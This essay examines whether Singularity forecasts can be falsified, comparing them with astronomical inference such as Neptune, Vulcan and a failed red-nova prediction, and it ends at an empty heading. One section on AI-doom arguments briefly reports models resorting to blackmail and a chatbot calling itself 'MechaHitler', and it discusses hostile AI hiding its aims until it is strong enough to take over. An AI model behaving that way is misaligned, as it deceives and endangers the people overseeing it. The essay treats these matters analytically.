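# Can claims about the Singularity be scientific without direct observation?

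## What does a Singularity claim say, and what would make it scientific?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point in history when machines become more intelligent than people and then improve themselves, so that civilisation changes faster than anyone can follow. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed versions of the idea since the 1950s. Nobody has observed such an event, so all evidence for or against it is indirect. That evidence comes from observations of other things, such as computer chips, brains, present AI systems and the history of technology, which bear on the Singularity only through further assumptions. Critics have asked whether a claim that relies on such evidence can be scientific, and some have compared it to religious belief.

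The term "singularity" came from the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human life could not go on as before. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

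In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vernor Vinge quoted both men and connected the word "singularity" with superintelligent machines. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a wide public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he put the date around 2045 and wrote of a "rupture in the fabric of human history".

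*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), the overview chapter of a volume of essays for and against the Singularity, sorts the many accounts of it into two very different scenarios. In one, software minds enter a runaway cycle of self-improvement, with each generation more intelligent than the last and quicker to arrive. In the other, people enhance their own bodies and brains until a posthuman race emerges that has overcome ageing, disease and death. The two scenarios need separate evidence, since a result in machine learning has little bearing on the biology of ageing. The rest of this report covers only the machine scenario, and uses "the Singularity claim" to mean that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence and, by improving itself, change civilisation radically and fast.

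Eden and colleagues found that every account pairs acceleration with discontinuity. A claim has to define both terms before anyone can test it. Writers have variously measured acceleration by computations per second per dollar, economic output, the density of energy flow, and the spacing of milestones in evolution. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams proposed using the amount of coal that a society burns. These measures need not accelerate together. Computing, for example, has become cheaper very quickly through decades of unremarkable economic growth. The discontinuity lasts a few hours in some versions and years in others.

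Kurzweil and others also borrow from black holes the idea of an event horizon, a boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing. They argue that people may be unable to understand superintelligent minds, and so cannot predict what happens after such minds appear. If they are right, a Singularity claim can be tested only on what it predicts up to that point.

### Three claims in one

A Singularity claim has three parts. The possibility claim is that people can build machines of human-level or greater intelligence. The feedback claim is that AI systems that improve AI accelerate progress. The date claim is a prediction of when the Singularity will happen.

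A single working machine would establish the possibility claim. Failures to build one are little evidence against it, because the next attempt may succeed, so its opponents have mostly tried to prove that such a machine is impossible. Vinge mentions two of them, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. Penrose held that mathematicians grasp truths that no computation can reach. If he is right, a computer must always lose at some intellectual activities. Searle argued that a program manipulates symbols without understanding them. This does less damage to the possibility claim than people often suppose, because Good's definition concerns what the machine can do, and a machine that outperformed everyone at physics and engineering while understanding nothing would satisfy it.

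The feedback claim is where Good's argument moves fastest. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. It doesn't follow from that alone. Suppose the first machine takes *T* years to produce its successor, and each later generation takes *r* times as long as the one before. The time for endlessly many generations is

*T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + …

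which adds up to *T*/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1. With *T* at two years and *r* at one half, the whole infinite series fits into four years. With *r* equal to 1, new generations arrive at a steady pace, and with *r* above 1 they arrive more and more slowly. Yet in all three cases every machine is better than its predecessor and designs the next one, exactly as Good supposed. Everything hangs on whether design problems get harder faster than the designers get better, which is an empirical matter. (A small *r* is not quite enough either. If each generation also brings a smaller gain than the last, the machines may arrive in a rush and level off at something unimpressive.)

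Predicted dates for the Singularity mostly come from what Eden and colleagues call the Argument from Acceleration. It has three premises: technological progress has long been accelerating; there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades; and if it does, the results will transform bodies, minds and economies. The conclusion is that this transformation will probably occur. Critics of the premises have mostly disputed the second. The physicist Theodore Modis, for example, replies that technological progress that appears to be accelerating always levels off eventually.

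Some of the claims about possibility, feedback and timing could be true while others are false. Machines might match people and then improve at the same slow rate as before, which would make the possibility claim true and the feedback claim false. Or both might be true and every published date wrong by a century. Someone who hears that "the Singularity" has been refuted or confirmed should ask which claim the speaker means.

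### Four answers to what makes a claim scientific

Eden and colleagues wanted their contributors to recast the hypothesis as "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture", and sent them fifteen questions, including what the conjecture's empirical content is and whether anyone could refute it. The term "falsifiable" comes from the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in *Logik der Forschung* (1934) that a claim belongs to empirical science if some possible observation would contradict it. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. A theory earns its standing by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Popper meant falsifiability to mark the boundary of science, not to test truth, which people who use the term in arguments about AI tend to forget. An unfalsifiable claim can be true, but its holder would never have to give it up, whatever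 happened.

Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard too strict about single failures. Scientists keep a good theory despite many results that don't fit it, and they are often right to. In 1970 he proposed judging a whole series of theories over time, which he called a research programme. Its supporters keep a hard core of claims and adjust the assumptions around it when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments yield new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain facts already known. His usual example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which predicted that revolution would come first in the most industrialised countries. When it came in Russia instead, Marxists explained why afterwards. By this standard, forecasters of the Singularity may move the date, provided the new date comes with a new prediction that others can check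 sooner.

Bayesian philosophers of science treat support for a claim as a matter of degree rather than drawing a boundary between science and non-science. An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines through Bayes' theorem how much we should change our belief in the hypothesis. No decisive test is required, since many pieces of weak evidence may together give strong support. But if the evidence is about equally probable either way, it adds up to little or nothing. Good, an early Bayesian statistician, accordingly stated his forecast as a probability.

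Larry Laudan, an American philosopher, argued in 1983 that the search for a single criterion separating science from non-science had failed and should stop. If falsifiability is enough to make a theory scientific, then the flat Earth theory qualifies, because observation can contradict it and has. If falsifiability is required, then science must exclude some respectable statements that something exists. Laudan had made a similar point the year before, after a federal judge in Arkansas ruled creationism unscientific partly on the ground that it could not be falsified. He objected that the claim that the Earth is only a few thousand years old is testable, and that tests have shown it to be false. He advised asking what evidence supports a belief instead of whether the belief is scientific. Other philosophers have since answered that the boundary can be real without resting on one criterion,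 just as games differ from other pastimes even though no single rule separates them.

Laudan's advice seems right for the Singularity claim as a whole, because it is too mixed for one label. But Popper's question is still worth asking about each part, since the answers differ.

### Why one failed prediction rarely settles anything

Popper's picture is complicated by the fact that hypotheses hardly ever yield predictions on their own. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed this out about physics in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general in 1951. Deriving an observable prediction from a hypothesis *H* requires auxiliary assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, such as that the instruments work, that nothing interferes, and that some quantity has the value people think it has. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that *H* and the assumptions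 are not all true, without showing which are false.

Vinge's paper describes a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992, titled "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". The participants broadly agreed that minds can exist on something other than biology, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. The majority expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the computers of 1992 short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

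If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a common version of Moore's law, a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or fifteen years, and parity arrives around 2007. A ten-billionfold increase takes about thirty-three doublings, or fifty years, and parity arrives around 2042. Both calculations use the same possibility claim and the same trend, so the thirty-five-year difference comes entirely from one auxiliary assumption about neurons. When 2007 passed without a thinking machine, an observer would have learned that at least one of the claims behind the prediction was wrong, and could reasonably have blamed the assumption about neurons, the trend, or the further assumption that software appears as soon as the hardware can run it.

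This does not let scientists protect a theory forever, because they can test many auxiliary assumptions separately. People measure both the power of neurons and the price of computing, for example, for reasons unconnected with the Singularity. It also matters a great deal when the assumption was stated. A forecaster who names the weak assumption beforehand tells others what to check, whereas finding it only after the predicted date has passed is what Lakatos complained of.

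### Some day, by 2045, never

Even with every auxiliary assumption granted, the grammar of a prediction limits what observation can do to it.

| Statement | Can an observation verify it? | Can an observation falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| It will happen some day. | Yes, the event itself | No, there is always a later day |
| It will happen by 2045. | Yes, the event in or before 2045 | Yes, the end of 2045 without it |
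| It will never happen. | No, there is always a later day | Yes, the event itself |

Popper illustrated this asymmetry with perpetual motion. "There is no perpetual motion machine" is one way to state the conservation of energy, and a single such machine would refute it. No amount of searching can refute "There is a perpetual motion machine", because the searcher may have looked in the wrong place. Popper therefore put such bare existence statements outside empirical science. By the same rule, "the Singularity will never happen" is scientific, but its negation, "it will happen some day", is not.

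That may be a reason to distrust the rule, but it also shows a flaw in undated forecasts, which is that the forecaster doesn't risk being proved wrong. Adding a date fixes this only if the date doesn't move. A forecast of "within thirty years" that somebody renews every year is in effect undated. Vinge was aware of this problem. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years.

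Bayesian reasoning qualifies the table slightly. The passage of time can count against an undated claim, but only for people who have committed to some view of when the event will happen. Suppose someone gives the Singularity a 50% chance of ever happening and spreads that probability evenly over the next hundred years. After thirty years without a Singularity, 35 of the original 50 percentage points remain, against 50 for "never", so the probability that it will ever happen has dropped to about 41%. Someone who always expects the event just after the present moment never has to lower their estimate.

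A single outcome cannot refute a forecast that something is merely probable. Good called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was built, but his claim was not strictly false, since less probable things often happen. Such an outcome is evidence against the forecaster's judgement, but only weak evidence without a record of many forecasts.

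### What ran out in 2023

People quote Vinge's forecast most often, usually as "superhuman intelligence within thirty years", but his paper has three versions of it. In the abstract he wrote that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the body he wrote that he believed superhuman intelligence would actually be created within those thirty years. With Platt's remark in mind, he added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

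The symposium took place on 30 and 31 March 1993, so the first two versions fell due at the end of March 2023. By then nobody had built a machine that far surpassed people in all their intellectual activities, so the version in the body of the paper was false by Good's definition. The version in the abstract is harder to judge because it requires only the means to create such a thing. A defender could argue that the means existed by 2023 and only the know-how was missing. No observation would have settled the point, which suggests that this version was never much of a prediction. The third version does not expire until the end of 2030. Since Vinge said only that he would be surprised, a failure would again count against his judgement without strictly contradicting him.

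The phrase "greater than human intelligence" also leaves a loophole in Vinge's forecast. Vinge allowed four routes to it: conscious computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He also thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. On a generous enough reading, the forecast had come true before he made it. Good's definition rules out that reading, but Vinge's wording leaves room for it, so giving a date doesn't make his forecast precise.

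The expiry clearly did not refute the possibility claim, for the reason in the table. It did not refute the feedback claim either, because that claim concerns what superhuman machines would do to the pace of progress. No such machines existed, so nothing that happened up to March 2023 could support or refute it. The expiry did weaken Vinge's grounds for the date, which he described as largely the "amazingly steady" improvement of computer hardware. He had warned that writing the software would probably be tricky, with many false starts, and that in that case self-aware machines would come only after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. To his credit, he had identified the weak auxiliary assumption thirty years ahead, although he did not let it widen his dates by much.

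Vinge also predicted what would happen if the Singularity were *not* coming, though his critics seldom mention it. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because designers would be unable to automate their own complex work. The world would have some very powerful machines and no way to improve them further. This dated prediction about an earlier stage of the process was a much better test than waiting for 2023. The outcome was mixed, but on the whole it supported Vinge. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but the cause was heat, and the number of transistors on a chip and the total computing power that people could buy kept rising. This counts only modestly in his favour, since many people who expected no Singularity also expected computers to keep improving.

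Other predicted dates have also passed without a Singularity, as the thirty years did. The century Good gave ended in 2000. Henry Adams's 1909 formulas, which had history accelerating through a series of phases, gave a date of about 2025, though he was thinking of energy and human thought in general, not intelligent machines. Kurzweil's 2045 is still open. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust people who read dates off a single rising curve, but they give little reason to conclude that a Singularity cannot happen. Sceptics who draw that conclusion from them are treating evidence against a date as evidence against the possibility.

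### "What is the testable hypothesis?"

The best-known recent version of the complaint is in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. He wrote that people who warn of catastrophe hold a non-scientific position, and he asked them, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The only answer he reported hearing was that he could not prove the catastrophe wouldn't happen.

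Others have since applied these questions to the Singularity in general, but in his essay Andreessen uses them against the claim that AI will kill everyone. He does not deny the possibility claim and comes close to asserting it, since he holds that AI can help people do much better anything they now do with their natural intelligence, and take on challenges that have been out of reach without it, from curing all diseases to interstellar travel. He also expects productivity growth to "accelerate dramatically", but gives no figure or date. He would have as much trouble stating a testable hypothesis for that prediction as the people he criticises would have for theirs. He argues that AI won't turn on people because of what it is (mathematics and code, with no goals and no evolutionary history of fighting to survive), and he proposes no experiment to test that either.

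Two and a half years later Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, made the complaint at length and with more care in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published the same year by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. By their summary, the book argues that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will have alien preferences and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask for testable predictions about *earlier* systems, and call a theory without any "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

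The claim in the book's title, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", is a general statement that could in principle be refuted by one superintelligence with living people around it. But that test would come too late to help anyone. The demand for earlier predictions addresses this problem, and some people outside the authors' own camp agree with it. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum essay, fully accepts the demand, although its author was not much persuaded by the complaint that AI safety lacks one standard argument.

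Most of the Mechanize essay, like Andreessen's, does not address the possibility claim or the date claim, but one passage bears on the feedback claim. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that AI will go abruptly from too weak to resist control to too strong to stop, so engineers will get only one try. Barnett and colleagues argue that most technologies develop gradually, and that between helpless systems and all-powerful ones there is a wide middle ground where people can notice problems and fix them. If they are right, the discontinuity that Eden and colleagues found in every account of the Singularity is also in doubt.

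Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable, but they also argue that the evidence counts against it. These claims conflict, because a theory that nobody can test cannot have done badly in tests. They write that the theory "would most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. They also go through six incidents that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as signs of alien drives, such as a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and conclude that these support the opposite view, because the behaviour is recognisably human. Laudan found much the same inconsistency in the Arkansas judgment. Lakatos's terms fit the complaint better than Popper's, and Barnett and colleagues come close to using them when they describe a theory that only ever explains data after the fact.

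The fullest reply is a line-by-line commentary by a forum writer who signs as S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. points out that no present model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model with hostile aims would gain nothing by acting on them now. We should therefore expect good behaviour today whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right or wrong, and it is evidence for neither side. This is a fair answer to the argument that the absence of plots counts against them. But it also concedes much of the charge that their theory is unfalsifiable, because good behaviour, the most common observation, cannot count against it. S.K. does offer positive evidence, chiefly a chatbot's fixation on spirals, which hardly looks like a human drive. But neither side had specified beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and which as human, so both can claim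 the same incidents.

I think the best reply on the forums is that testability depends on whom one is arguing with. People who warned of doom were making predictions that could easily have failed if their opponent held that general AI was impossible this century, or that it would remain a passive tool. But if their opponent expects the same powerful, goal-directed machines and thinks they will turn out friendly, the two may not predict different observations until very late, which is equally a problem for the optimist. The symmetry is not perfect, because Barnett and colleagues hold that what a present-day model is trained on closely predicts how it will behave, and experiments could contradict that.

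Their standard also applies to the Singularity claim, especially the part about feedback. If AI systems that improve AI make progress accelerate, then systems that already do part of the research should speed it up to some degree. If laboratories hand over more and more of the work and the pace doesn't change, that counts against the claim. A defender could reply that no speed-up will appear until AI does all the research, because the remaining human work limits the pace. That may be true, but anyone who wants to rely on it should say so now, and say at what share of the work the speed-up should begin.

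## How does astronomy establish what no one can observe directly, and does the comparison hold?

Astronomy is the natural comparison for the Singularity claim because astronomers also reason about things they cannot reach. Nobody has sampled a distant star or watched one from birth to death, yet astronomers know what stars contain and how they age. A defender of the Singularity claim can fairly ask why indirect evidence is good enough for stars but not for machines. The answer depends on how astronomers make their inferences and whether any of those inferences resembles a forecast.

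### The chemistry of stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies but would never be able to study their chemical composition. (The English version in *Between Newton and Einstein*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, refers to planets, but his French word, *astres*, includes the stars.) He had good reason to think so, because chemists had to handle a substance to analyse it and could not do that with a star.

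In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen found a way to identify chemical elements from their light alone. A glowing vapour of any element gives off a few exact colours, which appear as bright lines when a prism spreads the light out. Kirchhoff and Bunsen matched these lines to elements in the laboratory. Kirchhoff also showed that a cooler vapour in front of a hotter source absorbs the same colours it would give off when glowing, which leaves dark lines. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in sunlight more than forty years earlier without knowing what caused them. Two of them exactly match sodium's pair of bright lines, so the Sun's outer layers contain sodium.

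This inference needs the auxiliary assumption that sodium in the Sun absorbs the same colours as sodium in Heidelberg. Astronomers could not check this on the Sun, but they could check its consequences. In 1868 observers found a yellow line in the Sun's light that matched no known element. Norman Lockyer attributed it to a new element, helium, and in 1895 William Ramsay found the gas on Earth with the same line in its spectrum. Working out how much of each element a star contains took longer, because the strength of a line also depends on temperature. When Cecilia Payne allowed for this in 1925, she found that stars are mostly hydrogen. Henry Norris Russell, a leading astronomer of the time, told her the result was impossible, and in her thesis she called it almost certainly not real. Four years later Russell reached the same result by a different method.

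Comte wrongly concluded that no one could ever learn the chemistry of stars because no method for doing so existed yet. Anyone who says that no observation could ever bear on the Singularity risks the same mistake. But this gives little support to claims about the Singularity, since claims about the chemistry of stars also had no support until someone invented a method for testing them.

### Neptune and Vulcan

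William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Within a few decades the planet had strayed from the path that Newton's law of gravity predicted, even after astronomers allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. According to the University of Maryland notes, they could have ignored the discrepancy, given up Newton's theory, or looked for something missing from the calculation. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each supposed that an unknown planet farther out was pulling on Uranus, assumed a distance for it, and calculated what mass and position would produce the discrepancy. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at the place Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune within one degree of it.

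Le Verrier put Neptune about a fifth too far from the Sun, but he got its direction right, which was all Galle needed to find it. Astronomers also suspected that Sirius had an unseen companion star because its path wobbled, and an observer saw the companion in 1862.

In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun shifts slowly, and the pull of the known planets didn't account for all of the shift. Later measurements put the unexplained part at 43 seconds of arc per century, little more than a hundredth of a degree. He proposed another unseen planet, inside Mercury's orbit, which became known as Vulcan. A country doctor reported that he had already seen it cross the face of the Sun, and more sightings followed over the next two decades, but nobody could confirm any of them. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounts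 for the 43 seconds without an extra planet, so this time the fault was in Newton's theory.

Le Verrier reasoned about equally well when he predicted Neptune and when he predicted Vulcan, and he couldn't have known from the logic alone in 1859 that Vulcan didn't exist. Astronomers found out by looking, which took hours for Neptune and decades for Vulcan. An argument for the Singularity could be as good as Le Verrier's and still leave open whether the Singularity will happen, because nobody can observe it until it does.

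### Stars of every age

No one can watch the Sun go through its whole life, because it will shine for about ten billion years and people have had telescopes for only four hundred. In 1789, Herschel suggested a way around this problem. He compared the sky to a garden where plants at every stage, from seedling to withered stalk, grow side by side, so an observer can learn the stages of a single plant's life by looking at many plants at once.

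One look at the sky doesn't show which stage of a star's life comes first, however. Many early astronomers supposed that stars start hot and cool with age, so they called hot stars "early-type" and cool ones "late-type". Astronomers still use these names, although they have abandoned the theory. Nuclear physics eventually gave the right order. A star's fuel supply is roughly proportional to its mass *M*, but its brightness, and so the rate at which it burns fuel, grows roughly as *M*³·⁵. Its lifetime is therefore roughly proportional to *M*/*M*³·⁵, or *M*⁻²·⁵. By this rule, a star of ten solar masses lasts about thirty million years, roughly one three-hundredth of the Sun's lifetime.

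Astronomers can test this in star clusters. The stars in a cluster formed at about the same time, so the heaviest should be the first to exhaust the hydrogen in their cores and swell into giants. In older clusters, lighter stars should have done so too. Astronomers see this pattern in many clusters.

Nobody can study the Singularity this way. It would require surveying many civilisations, including some that had already built superhuman machines, and we know of only our own, which has not. Someone who sorts the history of technology into stages and declares that the last stage comes next is in the position of the early astronomers, but without many examples to compare.

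### What counts as observing

So far "directly observed" has meant something like "seen". The philosopher Dudley Shapere argued in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982) that scientists use the phrase differently, and his main example was the Sun's core. Light from the core scatters so often on its way out that it takes many thousands of years to reach the surface, and by then it carries almost no information about the core. Neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with anything, leave the core at once and reach Earth in about eight minutes. Astrophysicists therefore said they were observing the core directly when they detected these neutrinos.

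Raymond Davis detected neutrinos from the Sun with a tank of about 380,000 litres of cleaning fluid, nearly 1,500 metres down a gold mine in South Dakota. Occasionally a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon. Every couple of months Davis flushed out the few argon atoms that had formed and counted them as they decayed. Nothing in this procedure looks like the Sun, but Shapere agreed with the astrophysicists who called it direct observation. On his account, people observe an object directly if a suitable receptor receives information from it without interference on the way.

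The drawback is that judging whether both conditions hold takes a good deal of physics. Davis found only about a third of the neutrinos that theory predicted. The error could have been in the theory of the Sun, the chemistry of the tank, or beliefs about what happens to neutrinos on the way. In 2001 and 2002, physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada showed that neutrinos change type as they travel, and Davis's tank could detect only one type. The theory of the Sun had been right, but the information had changed on its way to the tank, which nobody knew when Shapere wrote.

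Even this broad definition of observation excludes the Singularity. Shapere's definition requires a signal to travel from the object to a receptor, and no signal arrives from an event that hasn't happened. Astronomers can observe many things that once seemed unobservable, because those things are only far away or hidden behind something.

Ian Hacking had a different worry about astronomy. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983) he held that the best reason to believe in an unseen thing is that people can use it to affect something else. Physicists spray electrons onto a tiny metal ball to change its charge, and "if you can spray them then they are real". Nobody can manipulate a galaxy like this. In a 1989 paper Hacking concluded that we should not take astrophysicists' theories about remote objects as literally true. His example was gravitational lenses, masses whose gravity bends the light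 of whatever lies behind them. Shapere replied in 1993 that astronomers do use these lenses, without having to manipulate them, to study the distant galaxies whose light they magnify.

Shapere's argument seems stronger. Besides, much of what astronomers know about stars comes from manipulating things on Earth, as Kirchhoff did with sodium flames. But if Hacking is right, AI researchers are in a better position than astronomers, because they can intervene on the systems they study, which astronomers can't do with stars. Researchers can give a model more computing power, remove part of its training data, or put it to work on AI research and time the results. They learn only about present systems this way, though, and someone still has to argue from those to a Singularity.

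### The stars that were going to merge in 2022

The closest comparison with a Singularity forecast is an astronomer's forecast of a single event. Most of these, such as eclipse forecasts, are routine and correct. In *Prediction of a red nova outburst in KIC 9832227*, Molnar, Van Noord and colleagues (2017) forecast that two stars would merge in about 2022 in an outburst visible to the naked eye. They noted that nobody had yet successfully predicted any major type of stellar outburst.

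KIC 9832227 is a contact binary, a pair of stars so close that they touch. They circle each other every eleven hours, and the light dips each time one passes in front of the other, so astronomers can time the orbit very precisely. Molnar and colleagues took another pair, V1309 Scorpii, as their model. It had flared up in 2008 as a red nova, a rare kind of outburst that is usually brighter than an ordinary nova and fainter than a supernova. Astronomers then went back through survey images from before the outburst and found a contact binary whose orbital period had shortened at a growing rate. They described the period *P* at time *t* with the formula

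*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ exp(*τ*/(*t* − *t*₀))

Here *P*₀ is the original period, *τ* sets the timescale of the shortening, and *t*₀ is the date of the merger. While *t*₀ is far off, the exponent is close to zero and the period hardly changes. As *t*₀ approaches, the period falls faster and faster.

With timings of KIC 9832227 from 1999 to 2016, the best fit for *t*₀ was 2022.2, give or take 0.7 years. This forecast relied on a decrease of less than two seconds in the eleven-hour orbit over those seventeen years, according to the fitted formula. V1309 Scorpii's orbit, by contrast, had shortened by 2.2% by the time the star flared up.

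When astronomers first proposed the star as a merger candidate in 2015, they named two conditions it would have to meet before anyone took it seriously. Its orbital period had to be shortening faster than in the ordinary contact binaries in a survey of 569 systems. They also had to exclude a distant third star, which would swing the pair towards and away from Earth and make the dips in brightness arrive early or late even if the pair's orbit was steady. By late 2015 the period was shortening faster than in the survey systems. A third star would have needed at least 0.8 solar masses to explain the timings, and any ordinary star above about 0.5 would have shown up in the spectrum. New timings from 2015 and 2016 also followed the curve predicted from the earlier ones. The astronomers admitted that the formula for the curve had no physical basis, and that the two stars' masses didn't fit the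 leading theory of what triggers a merger.

The forecast failed when it was checked against archival data. Socia, Welsh and colleagues (2018), in *KIC 9832227*, hoped to strengthen it with unused observations from 2003, made by an instrument called Vulcan, but the 2003 eclipses did not fall on the curve. They tested the instrument's clock on another binary with a steady period and found it accurate to within twenty seconds. They then measured the older data again and found that the 1999 eclipse time was wrong by about an hour.

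They traced the error to a calendar convention. Astronomers often give times as a running count of days, and two common versions of the count differ by half a day. The published description of the 1999 survey gave the wrong version, though its preprint had the right one. This shifted the recorded eclipse times by twelve hours, which is about an hour more than the star's 10.99-hour orbit, so the false point fell almost exactly on the curve and looked plausible. Lawrence Molnar, who had led the original forecast, confirmed the error by showing that at the times in the published catalogue, the star would have been below the horizon at Los Alamos, where the survey's telescope was.

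No red nova appeared in 2022. The period does change, but Socia and colleagues think it merely fluctuates, as the periods of many contact binaries do. Others have gone back to the idea of a third star. *On the hierarchical triple nature of the former red nova precursor candidate* (2019) favours one. Salinas and Howell (2023), in *A speckle search for the outer companion of KIC 9832227*, found no companion between 11 and 678 times the Earth–Sun distance that could explain the changes, though a closer one remains possible.

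Few Singularity forecasts have been as scientific as this failed astronomical one. It gave a date with a margin of error and named its tests beforehand, and other astronomers refuted it four years before that date. But it also shows that passing a test can be weak evidence for a forecast. The timings from 2015 and 2016 were genuine and followed the curve, but ordinary wandering could also have produced them.

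### The asteroid that was going to miss

On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. Within days, calculations showed that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The probability of impact passed 1% at the end of January 2025 and reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). That probability fell sharply within a week, while the probability that the asteroid would hit the Moon slowly rose.

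| Date of estimate | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 | Chance of hitting the Moon in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| Later in February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| June 2025 | ruled out | 4.3% |
| After February 2026 | ruled out | ruled out |

These swings came from new measurements, not from any change in the asteroid. Its orbit follows well-tested laws, but each measurement of its position has a small error, which grows over eight years into a large range of possible positions. Suppose that range is 1,300,000 kilometres long, every position in it is equally likely, and Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies inside it. The chance of a hit is then 1%. If better measurements cut the range to 420,000 kilometres and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%. If further measurements leave Earth outside the range, the chance drops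 to zero.

Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* quotes Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, as saying that, commonly, "the odds of impact go up before they drop to zero". Astronomers still shouldn't have quoted lower odds in anticipation of the drop. Of a thousand asteroids with well-calculated odds of 3.1%, about 31 will rise to 100% and the rest will drop to zero, so the average stays at 3.1%. The rise in the odds was therefore no sign that they would keep rising. People who watch forecasters raise their odds of an early Singularity might bear this in mind.

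Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that telescopes about two metres wide followed the asteroid as the chance of an Earth impact in 2032 climbed to 3%. A full moon then stopped observations for about a week, and by the time the sky was dark again, only much larger telescopes could see the asteroid. Their measurements in the second half of February ruled out the Earth impact. A lunar impact remained possible because the asteroid soon became too faint to follow. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, most people expected not to see it again until 2028.

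The James Webb Space Telescope detected the asteroid sooner, on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was as faint as a single almond at the distance of the Moon (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures from before and after these observations, so a reader can redo the calculation. Before them, the positions that would have meant a lunar impact spanned 2,630 kilometres along the line of greatest uncertainty. Their centre was about 9,800 kilometres from the best estimate, which had a standard error of 23,000 kilometres. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of impact was about 4.2%, very close to the published figure. The new observations reduced the standard error to 720 kilometres and moved the best estimate to about 20,000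 kilometres from the nearest impact position, or 28 standard errors. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre.

Those observations also tested the forecast. In February 2026, the asteroid was half a standard error from the position in the sky that the old orbit predicted. De Wit and colleagues found no possible impact on Earth in the next hundred years, and Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, extends that finding to the Moon.

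De Wit and colleagues calculated that if an asteroid on the same orbit had been only about ten metres across, telescopes on the ground would have lost it in early February 2025, with the odds of an Earth impact still above 1%. Without a space telescope, those odds would have stood for years only because nobody could see the asteroid. Forecasts of the Singularity often have the same problem. If a probability stays at 10% for decades, the reason may be a lack of useful observations, so we shouldn't treat its steadiness as a sign of knowledge.

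### Past events leave traces

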